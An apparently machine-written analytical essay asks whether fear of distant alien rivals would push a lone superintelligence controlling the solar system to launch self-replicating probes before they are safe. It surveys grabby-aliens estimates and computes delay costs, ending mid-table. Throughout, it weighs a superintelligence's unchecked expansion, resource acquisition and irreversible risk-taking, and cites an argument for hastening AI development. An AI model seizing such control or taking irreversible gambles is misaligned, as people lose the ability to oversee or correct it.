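# Would fear of alien rivals push a lone superintelligence to expand before it is safe?

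## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence far more capable than any human at practically every mental task. Writers on the long-term future have often considered the case in which one such system controls the whole solar system and nobody can stop or overtake it. It could then settle other galaxies, and with no competitor nearby, it would seem to have as much time as it wanted to do this well. But other civilizations may also want to settle those galaxies, and some people think that merely expecting such rivals would make the system hurry.

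Suppose the system has finished designing probes that would carry its project to other galaxies, and could launch them this year. It estimates a one in ten chance that the design hides an irreversible mistake, such as a flaw in the probes' goals that every later copy would inherit. Another thousand years of checking would reduce that chance to one in a hundred. Meanwhile, civilizations it has never seen may be spreading through space it hoped to have, and it will not get whatever they settle first. Launching now gives it a 90 per cent chance of getting the whole territory, while waiting gives it a 99 per cent chance of getting whatever remains. With these invented numbers, the system should wait unless it would lose more than about 9 per cent of the territory during those thousand years. So it matters a great deal whether the true loss is anywhere near 9 per cent or many thousands of times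 smaller.

### What a singleton is

The usual word for an agent in this position is "singleton". *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, one able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a moral code that enforces itself widely enough. Any singleton can solve coordination problems across its whole world. One of Bostrom's examples of such a problem is a space colonization race, among descendants of Earth rather than against aliens, that would burn up the resources they were competing for.

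Bostrom writes very little about outsiders. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another, but a government of Earth would not count as a singleton if there were alien civilizations "within reach of Earth". On a strict reading, a singleton cannot have alien rivals within reach, so the question of how it would respond to them does not arise. But "within reach" is vague in the case that matters here. A civilization in a remote galaxy might be unable to harm the solar system for hundreds of millions of years and still be on course to take galaxies that Earth's superintelligence would otherwise have had. For this problem, it is therefore more useful to define a singleton narrowly, as a single decision-maker at the highest level in its own world, with no internal rival able to challenge it. This definition leaves open whether it has external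 rivals.

Bostrom's argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) depends on the absence of such rivals. He worries that unguided competition might favour beings that toil without enjoyment, or without any consciousness at all. A merely local power could not prevent this, because the resources it used to protect enjoyment would not go to growth, and powers with no such scruples would outgrow it. A singleton could, since it "would lack external competitors" and so could divert resources from growth without being outgrown. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that a singleton could put off wide-ranging space colonization until it had the technology to guarantee its own long-term stability. For instance, it might give every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on, and keep tightening the checks until the chance of defection approached zero.

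This is the agent whose patience is in dispute. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a later book by Bostrom, describes a similar agent, the "wise singleton". It defines "wise" as patient and savvy about existential risks, and "singleton" as internally coordinated and unopposed. Neither agent has a competitor that could gain from its waiting. Bostrom does not discuss in his essays how long the same agent would wait if it had very distant competitors.

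### Probes, fronts and the edge of reach

A self-replicating probe is an automated spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination and sends them on. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, traces the idea to the posthumous writings of the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1960s. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) makes the most detailed case for using such craft between galaxies. It distinguishes the replicator, which has to arrive and start copying, from the whole probe, which must also carry whatever it needs for braking. Its model replicator weighs 30 grams, with an older and very conservative 500-ton design as an upper limit. By its estimate, about six hours of the sun's energy would be enough to begin colonizing the entire reachable universe. If that is even roughly right, the agent would have enough resources to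 expand. It might still hold back because a self-copying machine also copies its faults, into places where nobody could correct them for millions of years.

Many probes spreading outwards produce an expansion front, the moving outer edge of the region a civilization has settled. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) models the settled region as a sphere that grows in all directions at a fixed fraction of the speed of light. It also gives every expanding civilization the same speed, because the difficulty of launching faster craft rises steeply over a fairly narrow range of speeds, so all of them face much the same practical limit. When speeds are equal, where two fronts meet depends largely on when each civilization launched, which is why delay matters to the argument. The sphere is an idealization. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, works out a launch plan that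 would minimise the latest arrival time. In that plan, the probes fly straight to near and far targets at different speeds and reach all of them at the same time, so no edge moves outwards. Kipping treats the front as either a literal wave or an envelope around a dense enough swarm of aimed probes, which seems good enough for estimation.

No front can advance for ever, because the expansion of space is accelerating and the more distant galaxies recede too fast for anything leaving now to catch them. The reachable universe is the set of galaxies that a probe could still get to. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region that light leaving now could reach the affectable universe, and puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years. It holds less than 5 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can now observe, and it is shrinking. A probe would not get as far. Sandberg reports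 a calculation in which a single launch at half the speed of light reaches only about 4 billion light years, measured by the current distances between galaxies. These limits assume that the acceleration continues, as the standard cosmological model implies. Ord cautions that the model is not settled science, and that a replacement without accelerating expansion would need a new analysis.

If intergalactic settlement takes so few resources, somebody might have done it already. The Fermi paradox is the mismatch between the apparent likelihood of intelligent life elsewhere and the complete lack of evidence for any. People usually discuss it for the Milky Way alone, but Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the mismatch is much greater, because probes from millions of other galaxies would have had time to reach this one. Kipping shows how rare civilizations that spread like this must be, using a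 deliberately simple model with three inputs: how often galaxies give rise to a self-propagating expansion, how fast it moves, and when the earliest ones could start. If expansions moved at only a tenth of the speed of light and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full by now if they began more often than about once per million galaxies. For expansions close to light speed, the figure is once per billion galaxies.

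Even if rivals are rare, some may still exist, and an empty sky is poor evidence against the ones that would matter most. When a civilization expands at nearly the speed of light, its light travels only slightly ahead of its front. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) concludes that the faster a civilization expands, the less likely anyone is to see it, because an observer has to be in the narrow zone that the light has reached and the front has not. Some people go further and treat the timing of humanity's appearance as evidence that rivals exist. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *What Is At Stake?* that humans appeared very early in the history of the universe, and that the best explanation is a deadline: "grabby" civilizations, which expand steadily and keep what they take, will control all of space within a billion years, so anyone who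 was going to appear had to do so before then.

### Why it might want galaxies

None of this would matter to a superintelligence that was content with one star, but it would have reason to want more, because matter and energy are useful for almost anything. An agent that wants more of something, whether happy lives or mathematical proofs, can produce more of it with two galaxies than with one. An agent with a more modest aim could still use the extra material for computing power or defences. Since one working probe makes all the others, expansion would take so little effort that even a slight benefit would justify it. *Superintelligence 8* repeats an estimate that the resources open to a spacefaring civilization could support at least 10^85 computational operations, the equivalent of 10^58 emulated human lives.

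How far the argument stretches depends on the goal. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) takes the case of a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in its home galaxy. Such an agent could still have reason to expand, but only up to a boundary beyond which the returns to it drop to exactly zero, and as much as seven eighths of the volume that its probes could eventually settle may lie outside that boundary. Rivals who took only the outer part would cost it nothing. (The same paper notes that expansion might carry on regardless, if every settled galaxy separately found its own value in settling the next.)

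The more general thesis, that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, is called instrumental convergence, and philosophers dispute it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests it using decision theory, by supposing that an agent's desires are random and asking which choices rationality would then favour. It finds several biases, including one towards preserving present desires and one towards choices that leave less to chance. Taken alone, the second seems to favour checking the probes for longer over launching them. We are therefore making an assumption about the agent's goals when we suppose that it wants galaxies, and another when we suppose that it values the last tenth of the territory as much as the first. Both assumptions need testing.

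### The shape of the estimate

Grant both assumptions for now. The agent has two things to choose, a waiting time w and a probe speed v, and it chooses them to make this product as large as possible:

expected territory = (1 − p(w)) × V(w, v)

The failure risk p is the probability that the agent permanently ruins its own project, and V is the territory it ends up with if it does not. Losing some probes to dust does not count as failure, since spares can make up for it. Preparation lowers p at a pace set by the safety time k, which is how long it takes to cut the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.7. If progress is steady, p(w) = p₀e^(−w/k), where w is the time spent waiting and p₀ is the risk of launching at once. Waiting also lowers V by a fraction r each year, though research during the wait may raise the probe speed v, and faster probes reach more galaxies.

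Because the chance of success and the size of the territory are multiplied together, another year of preparation is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than it shrinks the territory. Rivals who are certain to end up with half of the reachable universe, whatever the agent does, halve the value of every plan, hasty or slow, so they don't change which plan is best. Rivals speed the agent up only if their presence increases the share of the remaining territory that it loses with each year of delay.

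They could do that through the meeting time T, the time from launch until the agent's front first touches a rival's. If T is short, the agent's territory ends at a border with a neighbour, well inside the limit that cosmic expansion would have set, and a year's delay takes up a larger share of the time available to expand. If civilizations are sparse enough, rivals have no effect because, as Sandberg observes, the fronts would meet only beyond the distance that anything can reach. Rivals may also change the value of extra speed, since a faster probe can win space that a slower one would find occupied. They cannot easily change p or k, because the chance that a design hides a fatal flaw and the time it takes to find that flaw depend on the agent's own engineering, at least until the fronts meet.

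Much of the existing discussion leaves out one of the two factors in the product. Armstrong's blog post *To reduce astronomical waste*, which draws on the work with Sandberg, advises anyone who wants as many galaxies as possible to take their time and then go very fast, since small gains in speed outweigh even very long delays. The post explicitly sets risk aside for the sake of argument and assumes a civilization with no rivals. Including risk strengthens the case for patience, but the presence of rivals is supposed to overturn it.

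### The claim at its strongest

On this view, rivals affect a singleton the way competitors affect a company. A company with no competitors can test a product until it is satisfied. Once it has a competitor, it loses customers each month it keeps testing, so it releases the product with faults it would otherwise have fixed.

The cosmic version is harsher. Whoever reaches a region of space first keeps it. Sandberg assumes this because a defender able to turn matter into energy could destroy its holdings rather than surrender them, leaving an invader with a net loss. A company may win back a customer it lost last year, but the agent could never recover a galaxy lost this way. It also can't bargain with civilizations it has never met, or count on them to hold back. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* stresses that restraint requires everyone to agree, while expansion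 requires only one isolated decision to launch one spacecraft. So the agent has to assume that somebody is already on the way, and that the neighbours it finally meets will be the ones who did not wait. It therefore launches with much of the risk still in place, though it would otherwise have been willing to spend a million years removing the last traces.

Bostrom's reasoning about local powers lends this some support. On a large enough scale, a singleton with alien neighbours is a local power, and any resources it devotes to caution are unavailable for growth. Bostrom also allows that powers that expected to be outcompeted might cut back on what they valued before any competitor had overrun them. Fear of unseen aliens would be an extreme case of this.

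The nearest published argument is about humanity's policy on AI. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that alien civilizations will be in a race to colonize the galaxy and perhaps the universe, and that speeding up AI development on Earth may therefore be a wise, if paradoxical, precaution. The paper quotes an earlier work by Miller and Felton, who warn that a civilization that fails to colonize its neighbourhood risks losing resources to others and "being overcome by them". Much of the argument's force comes from the fear of destruction, which matters more for a planet with no defences than for a superintelligence with a solar system at its disposal. Naudé also concedes that humans may be projecting their own evolutionary habits onto machines, and that civilizations in a race may delay expanding until they are rich and advanced enough to win.

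Readers of *To reduce astronomical waste* had the same disagreement in the comments. One objected that the advice to wait holds only for someone who is alone in the universe or can speak for everyone in it, because anyone else who stops to do research may find that others have launched first and taken all the surrounding space. Another replied that such competitors would have to be close enough to stop you while you were still thinking. That is a fair point about survival, but a rival could take galaxies at the far edge of the territory without coming near the solar system, and how many it takes depends on how far away it started.

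## Estimating how near rival civilizations are

The meeting time depends on where a rival started and when. Suppose its home lies a distance D from the solar system, both fronts move at speed v, and the rival launched h years before the agent did. If we ignore cosmic expansion, the fronts close the gap at twice the speed of either one, so they meet after

T = ½ × (D/v − h)

If a rival a billion light years away launches in the same year and both civilizations expand at half the speed of light, T is one billion years. If the rival had a billion-year head start, T would be half that, and with a two-billion-year head start the rival would already be here.

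Nobody knows D or h for any civilization, and there may be no rivals at all, so researchers have to rely on statistical estimates. They assume that expanding civilizations start at random places, at a rate that may change over time, and look for a rate that fits the few facts available: humans exist, they appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, and no civilization seems to have taken over this galaxy or any other we can see. Most of the disagreement is about what those facts are evidence for.

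### The grabby aliens model

The best-known estimate comes from Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They scatter possible starting points at random through a simulated universe and let each civilization expand at the same speed. They then delete every starting point inside territory that another civilization already holds. The remaining civilizations make up one sample universe, and each has a nearest neighbour and a meeting time. The model has three inputs: how steeply the birth rate of grabby civilizations rises over time, how common these births are overall, and how fast the civilizations expand.

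The steepness comes from the "hard steps" model of evolution, which Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Intelligent life may have required several unlikely developments in sequence, such as the origin of life itself. A step is hard if its average waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one hard step within a time t is then roughly proportional to t, and the chance of completing n of them in a row is proportional to tⁿ. With six hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64, and a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times likelier to produce a civilization. (The same mathematics has described cancer since 1953, because a cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous.)

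Earth's history gives a rough estimate of n, the number of hard steps. On the rare planets where every hard step succeeds in time, the steps tend to take about equal time, however much they differ in difficulty, and the time left after the last step is on average just as long. Earth's window is about 5.4 billion years, with about 1.1 billion left for complex life, which suggests about four steps. But life appeared only about 0.4 billion years after the planet became habitable, which suggests twelve or thirteen. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as a cautious middle value for large volumes of space and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible. The evidence from Earth is weak because it consists of two intervals from one planet, and the resulting estimates differ by a factor of three.

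The paper estimates the overall birth rate from when humans appeared. About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the sun, and some will last two thousand times as long. If their planets can support advanced life, the power law makes it far more likely to arise there, and most civilizations should appear in the very distant future. The paper calculates that more than 99 per cent of advanced life would come after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Humans would then be strangely early, which is why Hanson proposes that grabby civilizations will soon set a deadline for new civilizations to appear.

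This puts the deadline close. Suppose a rival front would reach our galaxy at an unknown date x, measured in billions of years since the Big Bang, and that every order of magnitude for x is equally likely beforehand. Given that humans appeared at 13.8, the probability that the front arrives later than x is (13.8/x)ⁿ. If the power n is 6, there are even odds that the front arrives within 1.7 billion years from now. An agent that launches now would meet it about halfway, so the deadline T would be roughly 0.85 billion years. For n = 12, T would be about 0.4 billion years, and for n = 3, about 1.8 billion. A higher n brings the deadline nearer because, if the deadline were distant, nearly all civilizations would appear just before it, and a date as early as ours would be unlikely.

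This argument supports some kind of deadline, but aliens are only one possible cause. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached, could equally well prevent civilizations from appearing later.

We can estimate the third number, the speed of expansion, from the fact that we see no alien civilizations. In the simulations, other civilizations hold between a third and a half of the universe when a typical grabby civilization is born. If they expanded slowly, many of their territories would look larger than the full moon from here, and we see none. Among expanding civilizations that started early enough and close enough for their light to have reached us by now, a share v³ would have reached us too, where v is the speed of their fronts as a fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light that share is one eighth, so seven eighths of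 them would be visible without having arrived. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, only about 27 per cent would be. An observer who lives in an unclaimed galaxy and sees nobody should therefore suspect that the fronts are fast. Hanson and colleagues find speeds below about a third of the speed of light very hard to reconcile with what we see, and they conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

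They give exact meeting times for two combinations of speed and power. At half the speed of light and a power of 6, one per cent of civilizations meet a neighbour within 19 million years, a quarter within 488 million, and three quarters within 2.226 billion. At three quarters of the speed of light and a power of 12, the figures are 6 million, 188 million and 882 million years. By the simple formula, and assuming simultaneous launches, the lower and upper quartiles correspond to neighbours that started about 0.5 and 2.2 billion light years away in the first case, and about 0.3 and 1.3 billion light years away in the second.

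The meetings come sooner in the second case mostly because the power is higher, rather than because the probes are faster. If every civilization in the model expanded at half the speed, they would start half as far apart and meet at the same dates, because our own date of arrival fixes the timescale. So a mistake about speed hardly affects the estimate of when civilizations meet, though it greatly affects the estimate of how much space each one holds by then.

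The model's treatment of cosmic expansion can bias the estimated meeting times in either direction. The main runs let the universe grow as time to the power of two thirds. An exponent of 0.9 fits its recent and near-future growth better and, like a higher n, makes the meetings happen sooner. But with either exponent a front could eventually reach any galaxy, so every civilization in the model meets another. In the real universe, where expansion is accelerating, civilizations that are sparse enough would never meet. The power law is also least reliable if humanity is among the first civilizations to arise, the case that gives the longest meeting times.

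### Dropping the hard steps

Kipping reports that Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged the hard-steps idea in 2025, and he thinks the challenge weakens the grabby aliens argument. One alternative to hard steps is that the timing depended on Earth's environment. Complex life was impossible until the crust cooled and oxygen built up in the air, but evolution may have needed little luck after that. The grabby model can accommodate some delay of this kind, because a fixed delay leaves less time for the hard steps and so lowers n. But if delays explain nearly all of the timing, long-lived planets lose their enormous advantage and humans no longer look very early, which leaves little for the deadline to explain.

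Kipping has also objected that the model assumes the same number of hard steps on every world. Hanson answers in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* that steps vary so much in difficulty that one number is probably far more likely than the others. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because nobody has observed evolution on other planets.

We can still estimate a meeting time without hard steps. The physicist S. Jay Olson had already built a model that does not use them, and *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* sets it out. In that model, expanding civilizations appear at a rate that follows the formation of Earth-like planets, with a lag of several billion years for evolution. The fraction of the universe that is still empty today is

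g = e^(−αv³s)

Here v is again the speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and s, about 1,268, combines the history of planet formation with the volume of space from which light could have reached us. Almost all the uncertainty is in α, which sets how often expanding civilizations appear. Before looking at any evidence, Olson regards values of α that differ by many orders of magnitude as equally plausible.

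Kipping simplifies further and gives every galaxy the same constant chance per year of starting an expansion. In his model, the universe is half full if expansions have started in one galaxy in a million and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, or in one in a billion and spread near the speed of light. These thresholds depend surprisingly little on when expansions could first start. Moving that date from 4.5 billion to 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang raises the threshold for the slower expansions to one galaxy in 240,000. The filled share also rises steeply with the rate at which expansions start, and ten times the rate that leaves the universe half full would leave it 99.9 per cent full.

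Kipping does not calculate a meeting time from these figures, and he declines to extend the model into the far future, when fewer stars will be forming. But running his equation a few billion years ahead seems reasonable. If rivals hold half the universe today, an agent launching now has even odds of meeting one within about 1.3 billion years. That time is about 0.5 billion years if they hold 90 per cent, 2.2 billion if they hold 30 per cent, and 5 billion if they hold 10 per cent. These times are the same at any speed, because slower fronts must be more numerous to have filled the same share of the universe. They assume a constant birth rate and would be shorter if the rate is still rising.

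The meeting times from the grabby model therefore do not require hard steps. If the universe is between a third and a half full, T is between one and two billion years, however the universe filled up. The hard steps provided a reason to think that the universe is that full. Anyone who rejects them needs another reason to think so, or has to accept that T could be a few hundred million years or ten billion, or that the meeting might never happen.

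### What our own existence is evidence of

The other main source of evidence is our own existence, and philosophers disagree about how to use it. Suppose two theories seem equally plausible at first, but a certain region of the universe contains one civilization like ours on the first theory and a thousand on the second. The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives more weight to theories on which more observers like you exist, so the second theory becomes a thousand times likelier than the first. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some chosen class. The two theories then stay equally likely, because somebody is in our position on both. SSA favours theories on which humans are typical members of the class.

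SIA has two opposing effects on estimates of rivals. The more easily civilizations arise, the more observers like us there should be. But if too many civilizations expand, they fill the universe early and leave no empty galaxies where observers like us could appear. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* shows that together these effects confine α to a range of about three orders of magnitude, however wide the initial uncertainty. In the median result, the universe is exactly half full today, which by the rule above gives a T of about 1.3 billion years.

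One simulation combines SIA with a broad range of estimates of how rare life is and the observation that no alien civilization has reached our galaxy. It assumes that probes travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light. In the simulation, rivals have on average already taken 95 per cent of the reachable universe by the time probes from Earth could get there. If Earth sent nothing, others would eventually reach about 70 per cent of the remaining 5 per cent (roughly 50 to 80 per cent, depending on the assumptions). At the median birth rate, Earth's probes arrive first in only 0.5 per cent of the reachable universe, but a minority of much emptier universes raises the average to 5 per cent.

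SIA also favors slower expansion, because slow fronts leave more room for civilizations like ours. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) shows that SIA divides the prior probability of each expansion speed v by v³. Someone who initially thought 10 per cent and 90 per cent of the speed of light equally likely would become 99.9 per cent confident in the slower speed. This hardly changes the estimated meeting time but greatly shrinks the estimated territory. After 1.3 billion years, a front moving at a tenth of the speed of light has covered about 130 million light years, while one moving at nine tenths has covered nearly 1.2 billion.

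Olson and Ord also find that SIA lowers the probability that a civilization at humanity's stage survives and goes on to expand. We can infer little from this about how near rivals are, because their density depends on the number of civilizations that reach our stage multiplied by the fraction that expand, and SIA raises the first as it lowers the second. A successful launch would also cancel the pessimism about survival, since whoever launched would have survived the dangers behind it.

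These are very strong conclusions to draw from the fact that we exist. The standard objection to SIA is the story of the "presumptuous philosopher", who is so sure the universe is full of life that he keeps betting on it despite growing experimental evidence against it. Olson thinks SIA is the weakest part of his own argument, and says he would not be very surprised if SSA or something else suited cosmology better.

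Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, by Tristan Cook, applies SIA and SSA to the same model, which has eight uncertain quantities. Under SIA, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe is below 0.1 per cent in the basic version. Under SSA, with humanity compared to other civilizations that have not yet begun to expand, Cook is about 85 per cent confident that our future light cone, the region we could ever affect, contains no grabby civilizations. Other starting assumptions about how hard it is for life to evolve give figures between 64 and 92 per cent.

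Hanson's team had also used SSA, implicitly, but reached the opposite conclusion. According to Cook, this is because they changed the comparison class halfway through. They estimated the number of hard steps by treating Earth as typical of planets that stay habitable for about five billion years, but judged humanity's earliness against civilizations on every kind of planet. If we consider only planets like Earth, several hard steps fit the evidence well, but humans are no longer very early, because such planets will stop producing civilizations within about 50 billion years. If we include all planets, our living on a short-lived one suggests that there were few hard steps or that long-lived planets are not habitable.

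Hanson (2022), in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, replies that our living on a short-lived planet is evidence against many hard steps only if there is no deadline. If grabby civilizations are about to fill the universe, long-lived planets never get to use their extra time. He adds that Cook's main assumptions favour an explanation without a deadline from the start. Their median for the longest time any planet stays habitable is about 10 billion years, while Hanson puts the actual median lifetime of planets at 5,000 billion. Their three medians for the number of hard steps are 0, 1 and 3.

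Hanson seems to be right that a deadline would remove the conflict. But this shows only that a deadline could explain our early arrival, and he accepts that few hard steps or short-lived habitability could explain it too. The disagreement is about how plausible each explanation was beforehand, which is partly a question for astronomy. If planets around red dwarfs, the small dim stars that live longest, can support advanced life, the case for a deadline becomes much stronger, and Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that rivals would then be likely even under SSA. Merely allowing for that possibility has less effect. When Cook tried a much wider range of habitable lifetimes, with a median of 500 billion years, the probability of being alone was still about 58 per cent. A superintelligence could study red dwarf planets before deciding how much to hurry.

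Cook also describes two sample universes in detail. In one, which fits the evidence especially well, rivals expand at 80 per cent of the speed of light and already hold 22 per cent of the observable universe. Their light has an even chance of reaching Earth within 1.5 billion years. An agent that was also expanding could make contact before that light reached Earth, because its front would be moving towards theirs. T is therefore between 0.9 and 1.5 billion years, depending on when the nearest rival launched.

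Cook chose the other universe because decisions made there would matter most to someone who values the future in proportion to the resources they control. It has only about 150 grabby civilizations in a volume the size of the observable universe. Their light would typically take 20 billion years to appear, which gives a T of roughly 9 billion years. A civilization from Earth would end up with about half the territory it could have had alone. An agent that wants as much territory as possible has a similar reason to give emptier universes extra weight, because in one of them it would have more to gain from launching well and more to lose from a mistake.

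### What searches have found, and what they could miss

Astronomers have looked for civilizations large enough to alter a whole galaxy. A civilization that uses a galaxy's starlight has to release the energy again as heat, which should be detectable in infrared light. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a 2015 survey by Griffith and colleagues that examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilization was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. Kipping, writing in June 2026, still starts from the absence of any detection.

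That survey doesn't rule out a civilization that uses half the starlight in every galaxy it holds. It also covered only 100,000 galaxies, which is about the number in our own supercluster, while Hanson and colleagues expect a single grabby civilization to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million. Because those galaxies were relatively nearby, the survey could easily have missed a rival that started half a billion light years away.

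T depends heavily on how much weight we give the empty sky. Olson and Ord leave open what fraction of the visible civilizations existing data would have revealed. If the data would have revealed all of them, SIA would no longer favour slow expansion, and the universe would probably be less than half full. If rivals expand at 80 per cent of the speed of light, their median share today would be about 30 per cent, which gives a T of about 2.2 billion years. At half the speed of light, their share would be about 8 per cent and T would be nearly 6 billion years. By the formula in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, rivals expanding at half the speed of light would still eventually take all but about 5 per cent of the universe. At a tenth of the speed of light, about 86 per cent would stay empty for ever.

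All of this assumes that expansion is visible, and it might not be. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) argues that civilizations run largely by AI would spread using small, slow probes, which in one example weigh 10 kilograms and travel at a hundredth of the speed of light. The probes would observe, keep archives and preserve life, so they would use little energy and leave only faint traces. The paper is conceptual and deals with our own galaxy, where Ivliev thinks even quiet expansion would probably have left something near the solar system by now. This would not help us detect quiet expansion in distant galaxies, where the traces would be far too faint for any survey to pick up.

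A civilization using most of its starlight could hardly hide the heat, but one that wanted resources could stay quiet by claiming a galaxy now and saving its resources for later. Olson mentions "stealth expansion", in which a civilization stays inconspicuous until late in cosmic history to avoid influencing potential competitors, though he doesn't find it a compelling explanation for the empty sky. A galaxy held by a quiet rival is just as unavailable to the agent as one that glows with waste heat.

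Hanson notes that his team did consider expansive civilizations that nobody has noticed yet. If they change their territory only subtly, astronomers might still find faint circular borders in the sky. We could then no longer infer from the empty sky that expansion is fast, but the argument from our early arrival would still work, provided we could tell if we were living inside somebody's territory. Rivals might then be slower and closer together than the standard estimate suggests, and we might meet them at about the same time.

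The table lists the meeting times in billions of years from launch. Hanson and colleagues' figures come directly from their simulations. The others are rougher because they come from running Kipping's equation forward or from converting Cook's dates of first sight into dates of first contact.

| Case | Meeting time T (billions of years) |
|---|---|
| Hanson and colleagues, half the speed of light, power 6 | 0.019 (1st percentile), 0.488 (25th), 2.226 (75th) |
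| Hanson and colleagues, three quarters of the speed of light, power 12 | 0.006 (1st percentile), 0.188 (25th), 0.882 (75th) |
| Kipping's equation, universe 90 per cent full today | about 0.5 (median) |
| Kipping's equation, universe half full today | about 1.3 (median) |
| Kipping's equation, universe 10 per cent full today | about 5 (median) |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, universe that fits the evidence well | about 0.9 to 1.5 |
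| Center on Long-Term Risk, sparse universe where decisions matter most | about 9 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, SSA | probably never (about 85 per cent confidence) |

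## Working out what a year of delay costs

Even if there are no rivals, delaying expansion wastes starlight that could support human lives. The usual starting point for estimating this loss is Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which counts about 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes our own galaxy. If machines around each star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10^17, every century of delay in settling those stars forgoes about 10^38 human lives, or 10^29 a second. Even if each star could support only ten billion biological people, the loss would exceed ten trillion lives a second.

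Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speed, despite these numbers. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses a tiny fraction of what they could support, while a catastrophe that prevented settlement would lose all of it. He estimates that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Ten million years is one per cent of a billion, so the figure assumes that galaxies stay useful for about a billion years. If they stay useful for longer, the acceptable delay is longer too.

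Bostrom's argument works best for someone who adds up lives and doesn't care when they occur. He thinks it could still hold with a modest preference for the near future, but that preference would have to be very slight for an agent that might wait millions of years. If the agent valued each year one part in a million less than the year before, it would lose more from that alone than from any delay considered below.

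Starlight may also be the wrong measure of what is lost by waiting. Ord points out that stars radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light. An agent that could turn a reasonable fraction of ordinary matter into energy would lose relatively little from the light that escaped while it waited, but it could never recover the galaxies that had moved out of reach.

The edge of the affectable universe, 16.5 billion light years away, moves inwards by about one light year each year. Because volume grows as the cube of the radius, the yearly loss of volume is three parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord gives it as about one part in 5 billion. With some 20 billion galaxies inside the limit, about three move out of reach every year. Another common estimate is slightly more than one a year. The number of galaxies depends on how many small, faint ones we include, but only the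 fraction matters here.

The radius itself seems secure if the standard cosmological model is right. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the limit at a redshift of about 1.8, as Ord does. Light from a galaxy at that distance reaches us stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond this limit.

At this rate, waiting a million years loses about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a hundred million years loses about 2 per cent. The loss becomes serious only at around a billion years, when it reaches roughly 20 per cent. These proportions are nearly the same for any probe speed between 2 per cent of the speed of light and the speed of light. They also change little over time, because the limit stays between about 16.5 and 17.3 billion light years away in ordinary distance while galaxies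 drift across it, so each year removes about the same fraction of what is left. In an empty universe, a one per cent better chance of success is therefore worth a wait of about 50 million years, several times longer than Bostrom's figure.

Bostrom discusses only a single supercluster because the larger the region we consider, the less certain we can be that aliens won't settle significant parts of it before we get there.

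### The border with a rival

We can use simplified arithmetic to estimate how much rivals add to the loss from delay. Suppose the agent and a rival expand towards each other at the same speed v, and the agent delays its launch by τ years. The rival's front advances vτ during the delay. The two fronts then each cover half of the remaining gap, so they meet vτ/2 closer to the agent's home than they would have without the delay. If the agent had not delayed, its front would have travelled for T years and covered vT before the meeting. The delay therefore reduces the radius of its territory in that direction by a fraction τ/(2T).

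Most of a sphere's volume is near its surface. Sandberg notes that the average point lies three quarters of the way out from the centre, and that most of the resources an expanding civilization could claim are therefore remote. A small cut in the radius removes about three times as large a fraction of the volume. If rivals surround the agent at the same distance on every side, and everyone keeps what they reach first, the fraction of its territory that it loses for each year of delay is about

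r = 1.5 / T

For a given T, the speed of expansion doesn't affect the fraction lost by waiting. Faster fronts meet further from home, but each year of delay also moves the border further, so the two effects cancel out.

After a delay of τ years, the agent gets (1 − τ/2T)³ of the territory it would have had without the delay. Each further year removes a larger fraction of what remains, and at τ = 2T nothing remains because the rival's front has reached the agent's home. The simple formula is close enough for delays much shorter than T, but long delays require this full expression.

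It also shows how much delay a reduction in risk justifies. If the risk of failure falls from 10 to 9 per cent, the chance of success rises from 90 to 91 per cent, a proportional gain of about 1.1 per cent. If we round this to one per cent, the agent should accept a delay of up to T/150 for each percentage point of risk the delay removes.

The table applies both rules to the meeting times from Hanson and colleagues' simulations. The assumed power is 6 in the rows for half the speed of light and 12 in the rows for three quarters.

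| Case | Meeting time T | Territory lost per year of delay | Wait worth one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals | none | 0.2 parts in a billion | about 50 million years |
| Half the speed of light, 75th percentile | 2.226 billion years | 0.7 parts in a billion | 15 million years |
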